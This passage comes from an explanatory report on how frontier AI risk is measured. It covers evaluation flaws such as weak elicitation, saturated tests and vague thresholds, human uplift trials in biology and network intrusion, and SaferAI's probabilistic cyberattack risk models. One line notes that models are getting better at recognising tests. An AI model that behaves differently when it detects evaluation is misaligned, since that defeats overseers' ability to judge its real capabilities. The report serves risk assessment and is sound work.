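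That sounds close to what CB-2 describes, but five teams is a small sample, the teams only wrote plans, and a specialist with a PhD is not necessarily one of the world's leading experts. Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how much the model added, though seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it.

An outside *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. The reviewers were less satisfied with the evidence, noting that the decision relied heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of this part of its work.

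### Tests that miss the ability in question

Some tests don't measure what the threat requires. In the DNA test, the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. Anthropic doubts that the scores meaningfully reflect biological viability and plans to drop the test.

Small technical choices can also affect scores. Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions before testing Mythos 5.1. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably considers differences of this size unimportant. But the model passed the 0.80 mark on one of the pathogen-planning tasks by only 0.01, so it would be a mistake to read much into that pass.

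In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues write that real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and that most assessments study a single model in isolation. They found few evaluations with representative numbers of human participants. In the red teaming of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's advice tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The same model might therefore be quite useful to a trained virologist but mislead a novice, and a test of the model alone would give one score for both.

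*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that many flaws become visible only when a stronger model finds a shortcut that the test's designers had not foreseen. If researchers then fix the test, they must rerun older models on it or lose the comparison over time. Scores on web-browsing benchmarks also depend partly on how often the model runs into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. The paper recommends more testing in real environments, where researchers can do a dry run first and step in when something breaks. That may work for software engineering, but researchers cannot carry out a biological attack to test a model, so developers will have to keep using proxies for the most dangerous steps. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which adds another source of error.

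### Weak elicitation

Many of these flaws can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation only lowers it, which makes it more worrying for safety. If testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, they may rule out a danger that a more persistent user would find.

The LessWrong reviewers suspected this in the RNA test. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that a suitable scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour and that the participants had received two to ten times the model's resources. Price is a rough way to compare people with software, and the model's low budget wouldn't matter if extra spending didn't raise its score. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish how the score changes as the budget grows,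 which would show whether the budget had held it down.

In a variant of the test, Anthropic gave models up to 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The reports may explain some or all of the gain, so this doesn't show that time and tokens alone would have helped. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could presumably afford more than $50 and keep notes on what it had already tried.

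Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers. It also suspects that the helpful-only version used in red teaming had more pronounced weaknesses than the released model. Those weaknesses were the main reason for ruling out CB-2, so this suspicion made Anthropic somewhat less confident in that conclusion.

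Outside testers have less time and often depend on the developer for information. When METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. The assessment is a useful check on how Anthropic interpreted its evidence, but it shows only to a limited extent whether Anthropic had drawn out the model's full ability.

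### Saturation

A test saturates when many models score near the top. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 98, the successor might be slightly better or vastly better, and the test can't show which. A saturated test also can no longer rule out a danger, because every new model passes it.

Recent Claude models beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic stopped giving those tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on a general index of capabilities, internal measures of how fast its research was moving, and its staff's experience working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic says it is less confident in its low-risk assessment than it used to be, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated. When a helpful-only version of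 the model scored in the range of concern on a test of running online influence campaigns, Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people the model was supposed to influence were simulated.

Developers can write harder tests, and *Open-World Evaluations* points out that saturated tests still help measure efficiency and reliability. A model that completes a dangerous task nine times in ten is more useful to an attacker than one that completes it once in ten. But a harder test only lets developers rank models again; it doesn't measure how much more dangerous a higher-ranked model is.

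Saturation also limits what a developer can conclude. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, so the company released it with stronger safeguards. This is a weaker finding than showing that the model can give such help, and it applies equally to a model just above the threshold and to one far beyond it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also uses coarse categories, and treats all three models in that family, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

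Developers sometimes conclude that a model has a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did when it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The classification thus determined which safeguards OpenAI needed, not whether it could release the model to the public.

### Thresholds without a clear edge

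Even a perfect test would leave some decisions open, because the thresholds are vague. In May 2025, Amazon's threshold for biological weapons depended on "material uplift" to non-experts, Google DeepMind's on whether a model could "significantly assist" an attacker with few resources, and OpenAI's on "meaningful" help to novices. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers have to judge for themselves what such words mean, and that this makes companies hard to compare.

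Anthropic's wording at the time was more specific in other respects. It compared full access to a model with the online resources of 2023, and assumed a funded attacker with up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge. An experimenter could almost design a trial from that description. But if the trial showed the success rate rising from 5% to 15%, for example, someone would still have to decide whether that was significant.

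The same problem arose with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a new planning exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have reached it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the next model is close to CB-2.

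Putting a number in a threshold makes disagreements more specific, but it doesn't settle them. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI had made AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as three times. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed, and Mowshowitz objected. One can ask how METR reached 1.9, whether faster research means equally fast progress, and how sure Anthropic should be before deciding that it hasn't crossed the threshold. Another way to cross it is to fully automate AI research. In an earlier assessment based on less internal information, METR (2026) had thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could do this.

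*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes adding levels between the existing thresholds so that outsiders can follow decisions in the grey area. The added levels would make it easier to see a model gradually approaching a threshold. But each level would need its own cutoff, and if developers defined those cutoffs with words like "significant", they would have the same argument more often.

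### What a score leaves out of a risk estimate

Suppose that N people or groups make a serious attempt at a certain attack each year, that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, and that a successful attack kills D people on average. The expected number of deaths per year is:

N × p × D

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

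A capability score bears mainly on p, and only on part of it. To succeed, an attacker needs a workable plan, the materials and laboratory skill to carry it out, and enough luck or care to avoid being stopped. If each probability assumes success at the steps before it, p is the product of the three:

p = p(plan) × p(execution) × p(not stopped)

A test of planning ability is only partial evidence about the first term, because the attacker must also get past the model's safeguards and recognise good advice.

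Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of a workable plan from 10% to 60%, and the other two terms multiply to 5%. Then p rises from 0.5% to 3%. With two serious attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from about 1% to about 5.9%. With one attempt every fifty years, it rises from 0.01% to 0.06%. The model and its test score are identical in both cases, but the risk differs by a factor of about a hundred. A developer with a tolerance of 1% a year would have to stop in the first case but could go ahead in the second.

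The damage could vary just as widely. An attack that kills 20 people and one that kills 20,000 might require similar planning skills. A model could also directly raise N by encouraging people who would otherwise not have tried, or D by helping attackers make something deadlier, but a virology test score doesn't measure either effect.

Evidence about attempts has to come from elsewhere, such as police records, intelligence or the developer's own monitoring. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reported that Anthropic had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. This shows that some people seek such help, but it doesn't provide an estimate of N, because Anthropic can count only the users it detects on its own service, and potentially dangerous research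 may have a legitimate purpose. These users also seem different from the novices in the CB-1 threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that how test performance translates into risk is an open question. Some researchers try to answer it by estimating a probability for every step toward harm, which requires data or judgement that capability tests don't supply.

### Caution as a reply

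Developers can answer that a threshold is still useful without measuring risk if it triggers safeguards early enough. The Forum says that several frameworks have tiers that prompt action well before the risk becomes intolerable.

There is good evidence that companies have acted this way in biology. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* that it would treat its main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. According to ConductAtlas, which logs changes to companies' web pages, OpenAI explained such a decision by saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but chose a precautionary approach. Anthropic made a similar choice with Opus 4. With Mythos 5.1 it went further and restricted access to some biology research, even though it had concluded that the model fell short of CB-2.

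This reply answers the complaint about vague edges fairly well, since a developer that acts early doesn't need to know exactly where the edge is. It is a less convincing answer to the missing terms in the risk equation. Acting early means acting before risk reaches some level, and if nobody has estimated the risk or said how much is too much, nobody can tell whether the margin is a factor of two or a hundred. The margin might even be too wide, and block useful research for little gain in safety.

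Developers have also been less cautious in other areas. If Anthropic had treated automated research as it treats known biological weapons, an estimate of 1.9, possibly as high as three, might have led it to assume that the doubling had already happened. One possible reason is that precautions were easier to take in biology. Anthropic already had filters for biology when it classified Mythos 5.1, whereas it says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI capable of automating research would be safe.

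## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people do harm

Testing a model alone shows what the model can do, but most attacks would also depend on what a person could do with its help. Researchers measure that help, known as uplift, in controlled trials. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task and compare how many in each group succeed. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who used a model might also be more skilled or persistent, and researchers could mistake the effect of those traits for an effect of the model.

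Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen or break into a real company, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. In biology trials, the control group works without the model but normally has internet access, because a real attacker would have it too.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without a model and 20% succeed with one. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same ratio but a difference of only one point. Over 1,000 attempts, the first rise would add 100 successes and the second would add 10.

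A risk model needs the difference between the success rates with and without AI, because the number of extra successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by that difference. Ideally it has both rates, since absolute risk depends on the success rate with AI. The ratio of the two rates helps when real attackers have a different baseline from the trial's volunteers, but someone still has to supply the attackers' baseline, and the ratio may not carry over, since a success rate that is already 50% cannot triple.

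Some published ratios compare marks rather than success rates. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. A plan that earns 60 marks scores 2.5 times as high as one that earns 24, but both might fail.

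### From the first trials to 2026

The first well-known trials, both from 2024, found no clear effect. RAND, a research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with or without a model. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that luck alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and found small gains that were not statistically significant. Both trials used models now long out of date, and neither involved laboratory work.

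Few developers followed up quickly. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed seven of them in July 2025, it found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. Two small pilots took place in a laboratory. Anthropic's had eight participants and showed no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the other, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein fragment. Both pilots were too small to settle whether AI provides uplift.

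Larger trials came out in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at the laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on breaking into a practice computer network.

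| Trial | People and time | Outcome | Without a model | With a model | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 8 weeks | Completed three core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices, up to two months | Accuracy on biology problems | Varied by test | Varied by test | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
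| Yu and colleagues | 40 security testers, 8 hours | Found a weakness on the internal network | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4.3 (roughly 1.5 to 13) |

A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for the network trial is a rough calculation from the published counts.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They had no instructions and had to pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google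 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The design was unusually careful, in that the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and the people assessing the samples did not know who had used a model. The researchers relaxed the criterion for success on one task after the trial ended, but before they learned who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include the three companies that made the models, helped pay for the trial. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

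The group with the models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but Hong and colleagues saw signs of a modest benefit elsewhere. In keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out the people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike.

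The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend.

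The chat logs help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. Forty per cent of the model group never showed the model a picture of their work. More practised users might have got more help, although heavy users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

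### How large an effect a trial can detect

A null result can mean that a model doesn't help, or that too few people took part to show that it does. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and each person would have a 5% chance of succeeding without a model. The researchers should expect two or three successes in the control group. If there are three successes in that group, a standard test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level) gives a significant result only if at least 11 people succeed with the model. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, the trial's power is as follows.

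| True success rate with the model | Ratio to the 5% baseline | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6% |
| 15% | 3 | 24% |
| 20% | 4 | 51% |
| 25% | 5 | 75% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which this trial would reach only if the model raised the success rate to about 26%, more than five times the baseline. If the model only doubled the number of successful attackers, about 94% of such trials would find no statistically significant effect. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take more than 430 people in each group.

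Hong and colleagues had this problem because their tasks were harder than they expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, which would have given about 90% power with 75 people per group. Because only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to roughly 12%.

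The trial still makes it very unlikely that the models raise novices' success rate by 22 percentage points, the gain the researchers had planned for. Its counts are compatible with the models lowering that rate by up to about 10 points or raising it by up to about 7. A gain of five points is quite possible, and would mean about three-quarters more successes.

### Better answers and better plans

Novices gained far more on the computer-based biology problems, where those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Both biology trials used models from roughly the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The two groups of volunteers differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model can help people answer questions about laboratory work much more than it helps them do the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico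 Biology Tasks* also reports that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices may not have used all the help the models could give.

Anthropic's recent trials are small and mostly assess written plans. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet and served as the control group, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The protocols averaged 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, which was significantly better than the control group.

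The best protocol still had two critical failures, so none of them would have worked. If the outcome is the number of usable protocols, every group scored zero and the trial found no uplift. The falling failure count is a useful early warning, but it can't serve as a probability of success in a risk model. The count is also noisy. Participants in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5, fewer than participants in the later trial had with the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

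In June 2026, Anthropic reported "significant uplift" in a chemistry trial with seven PhD chemists using Claude Mythos 5 and three using only the internet. A trial that small provides little information about success rates. Even if five of the seven had succeeded and none of the three, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.17, Fisher's test). Anthropic graded the quality of the work instead of counting successes, which provides more information from a small group but again raises the problem of converting grades into probabilities.

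Some exercises that Anthropic calls uplift trials had no control group. In one, ten biologists all used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders judged how much the model had contributed. The crop-disease exercise had no control group either. Generalist biologists nearly matched specialists when the exercise used Mythos 5.1, but when Anthropic ran it with the older Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. With so few teams, luck could easily explain the difference between the two results.

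### Breaking into a network

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from cybersecurity. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 people for penetration testing, in which testers attack a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent, Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

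All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network. On an internal machine, 13 of the 20 people with AI found a weakness, compared with 3 of the 20 without. That is a gain of 50 percentage points, with a rough confidence interval of 20 to 70. The effect was large enough to detect with only 20 people per group. The AI user also earned the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the best individual score came from someone working without AI.

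The researchers ran the same AI system once without a human, and it failed to get into the internal network. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that testing the system alone would have understated what people could do with it. Fifteen of the AI users probed machines outside the permitted area, compared with two people in the control group.

A practice network is a closer stand-in for a real target than harmless cells are for a pathogen, because the attacker types much the same commands on a practice network as on a real one. The trial's main weakness is that it measures uplift over having no AI. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI tools for that work in the past year. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the marginal risk of releasing one more model to people who already have several.

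### Volunteers, attackers and changing models

An attacker may be more determined than a volunteer, have more than eight weeks, and work in a team, but has to work in secret and obtain materials without raising suspicion. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. These differences affect the trial's estimate in opposite directions. In an article for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors wrote that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

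Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Suppose a model multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4. A novice with a 6.6% chance gains less than 3 points, while an expert team with a 30% chance gains 12 points. There are far fewer expert teams, so it isn't obvious which group adds more risk, and a trial of novices can't settle it. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

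Controlled trials are also slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Anthropic, for example, had to choose its safeguards for Opus 4 before the trial that used the model had begun.

A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If a model substantially helps novices, its successors probably will too, unless safeguards prevent it, but a finding that a mid-2025 model doesn't help much is weak evidence about a model released a year later. In September 2026, Anthropic said it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. For Mythos 5.1, which it described as its most capable model yet, it reported no comparison with people working without the model.

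METR proposes large trials about twice a year, which researchers could use to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. This would work best where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can't take it back if a later trial gives a worrying result.

### What one measured step is worth

The best reply to these objections is that without imperfect measurements, risk assessors would have to rely on guesses, and the guesses about novices were poor. In a survey before the results came out, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 40.4%, but only 5.2% succeeded, so a risk model built on the planning figure would have overstated the success rate at this step almost eightfold. The control group's result was just as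 useful, because experts had disagreed about how often novices would succeed without AI. Forecasters' estimates of biological risk also converged after they saw the results and one another's answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

Measuring one step of a risk estimate leaves the uncertainty in the other steps unchanged. If an assessor is unsure by a factor of 10 how much a model multiplies a novice's success, and by a factor of 100 about everything else, such as the number of attackers, the risk estimate spans a factor of 1,000. If a trial narrows the multiplier to between 0.74 and 2.62, the span falls to about 350. That is still very wide, but it may be enough for a decision. For example, if the yearly risk is somewhere between 1 in 3.5 million and 1 in 10,000, the whole range is below a tolerance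 of 1 in 1,000.

METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results would require them.

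## Scenario models that put a probability on each step

A controlled trial can measure one step on the way to a harm, but estimating the risk also means putting numbers on all the other steps and combining them. SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, made the most direct attempt at this for AI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

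The team started with cyberattacks because criminals already use AI for them and because most of the harm can be counted in dollars. For each kind of attack, it estimates the expected damage per year:

groups of attackers × attempts per group per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

This is the earlier formula, N × p × D, with N split into two parts. AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones strike more often, and experts may have different views about each.

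### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, that 4% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 500 attempts, 20 successes and $20 million of damage a year. If AI lets each group make 8 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 6%, the groups make 800 attempts, succeed 48 times and cause $48 million of damage.

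The extra $28 million is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, compared with a world in which attackers have no AI. It isn't the marginal risk of any one company's model, since attackers who couldn't get that model might use another.

More attempts alone would have added $12 million of this increase, and a higher success rate alone would have added $10 million. The other $6 million appears only when both happen. SaferAI divides such increases using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the inputs here multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of the factor by which it rose. Attempts rose by a factor of 1.6 and the success rate by a factor of 1.5, so they account for 54% and 46% of the increase. A defender could use these shares to decide whether to work on limiting the number of attacks or on stopping more of them.

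### Splitting an attack into steps

Few people could say offhand how often an attack succeeds, so the team breaks that probability into smaller ones. Engineers have two standard ways to do this. An event tree starts with a triggering event, such as an employee opening a malicious email, and branches into the possible outcomes. The antivirus software either catches the attachment or doesn't, and if it doesn't, the intruder either reaches the main server or doesn't. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the events that would have to happen for it to occur.

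The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. At an AND gate, the attacker needs every step to work, so the probabilities multiply. The 4% in the example might be the product of a 50% chance of getting into the network, a 40% chance of then gaining an administrator's powers and a 20% chance of then encrypting enough files to do serious damage. If AI raised only the last of these, from 20% to 30%, the overall probability would rise to 6%.

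At an OR gate, any one of several methods is enough. If a phishing email works 30% of the time and a software flaw works 40% of the time, and the attacker can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. SaferAI adds a third gate for attackers who must choose one method. An attacker who picked each half the time would get in 35% of the time.

The team takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving from one machine to another. The team includes a tactic in the risk model only if failing at it would stop the attack, and leaves out tactics whose effect it has already counted elsewhere. It leaves out evading detection, for instance, because that is part of succeeding at almost every other tactic.

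Adding more steps does not always improve a scenario model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that narrow questions are easier to answer, but that a list of specific steps will miss some of the routes an expert would have considered when answering a broader question. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so the combined answer may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

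### Ransomware without AI

Before estimating what AI adds, the team needs a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI. The one baseline it published in full covers criminal groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing program, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom.

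| Input | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
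| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average ransom paid per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The nine probabilities multiply to 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would then succeed 128 times in total. At about $800,000 per success, the damage comes to $102 million a year.

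Some of these inputs rest on long chains of assumptions. To get ten groups, the team assumed that eight ransomware businesses had 700 affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with rented software. It assumed that about 200 of these were the right size, that 40% of the 200 would attack companies of this size, that 40% of those that remained would both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of that last group would break in through software flaws. For the ransom figure, the team started from a survey's average payment of $106,000, scaled it up to $550,000 using the gap between mean and median in an earlier survey, and assumed that 30% of victims pay.

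The number of attempts was even harder to estimate, because criminals don't report their failures. Murray and colleagues estimated 150 attempts a year from the groups' working capacity, 350 from the record of known successes, and 400 from a guess at how often a gang needs to get paid to stay together. They settled on 200. But they based the second and third figures on a success rate of about 10%, while the probabilities they gave for each step multiply to 6.4%. At 6.4%, those two figures become roughly 550 and 625, both above the team's high estimate of 500. The estimate of 200 could still be right, since the team trusted the capacity figure most, but anyone can find and dispute the inconsistency because the working is public.

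The team checked one part of its result against real data. If all ransomware affiliates earned as much per person as these groups do in the risk model, global ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but the calculation reuses the team's own guess at the number of affiliates. The check also covers only ransoms, while recovery costs make up about 80% of the damage in the baseline.

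A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested whether such reviews catch errors by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and large errors are easier to spot than small ones.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The team then estimated how the inputs change when attackers have AI. It wanted estimates for future AI systems as well as current ones, so it tied each input to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. It reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

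Experts then estimated how likely a group with full access to an AI system would be to succeed at a certain step, given the hardest task the system can reliably solve. Their estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty gave five points on a curve. Anyone who knows a new system's score can read an estimate off the curve without going back to the experts.

For the ransomware attack, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for every combination of ten inputs and five tasks, and gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence for each. The experts then discussed their estimates in a workshop and revised them. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since AI could hardly improve them.

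Some parts of a criminal's success are only weakly linked to the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means deceiving people. Murray and colleagues tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim. They admit that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Experts therefore learn almost nothing from the score when they estimate the ransom, and their estimates are guesses about AI in general.

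Saturation also limits SaferAI's scale. The top of the scale is a system that has saturated both benchmarks, so a system far beyond that point gets the same estimate as one that has just reached it. The "current" setting is also out of date, because it describes AI as of October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

### Simulated experts

Nine experts could cover only one kind of attack, which could take each of them up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

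For the ransomware attack, the team could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. If three quantities that are multiplied together were each 70% too low, the result would be too low by a factor of about 37. In the full calculation, the increases in total risk based on the human experts' estimates were in some cases more than ten times as large as those based on the simulated experts' estimates.

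Nobody knows which group's estimates were closer to the truth. The simulated experts made some clear mistakes, occasionally estimating that a system able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

### Combining the estimates

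The team links its inputs in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. An arrow means that the quantity it points to depends on the one it comes from, and each quantity has a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the quantities that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chances of success at each step and the damage, and from those to the total. Entering a higher score changes everything that depends on it.

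Each input is a range, so the team can't simply multiply single numbers. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer makes the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs:

1. The computer picks one expert at random.
2. For every input, it draws a value from a curve fitted to that expert's best guess and range.
3. It multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure and records it.
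4. It repeats this many times, 100,000 in the published ransomware results, and the recorded figures show how likely different totals are.

For probabilities, the team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%. For quantities it uses a relative of that curve, called PERT, whose mean depends on the lowest, most likely and highest values:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

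If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be as low as 2 or as high as 48, the mean is 15. The high end of the range raises the mean, so using only the most likely value would underestimate the expected damage.

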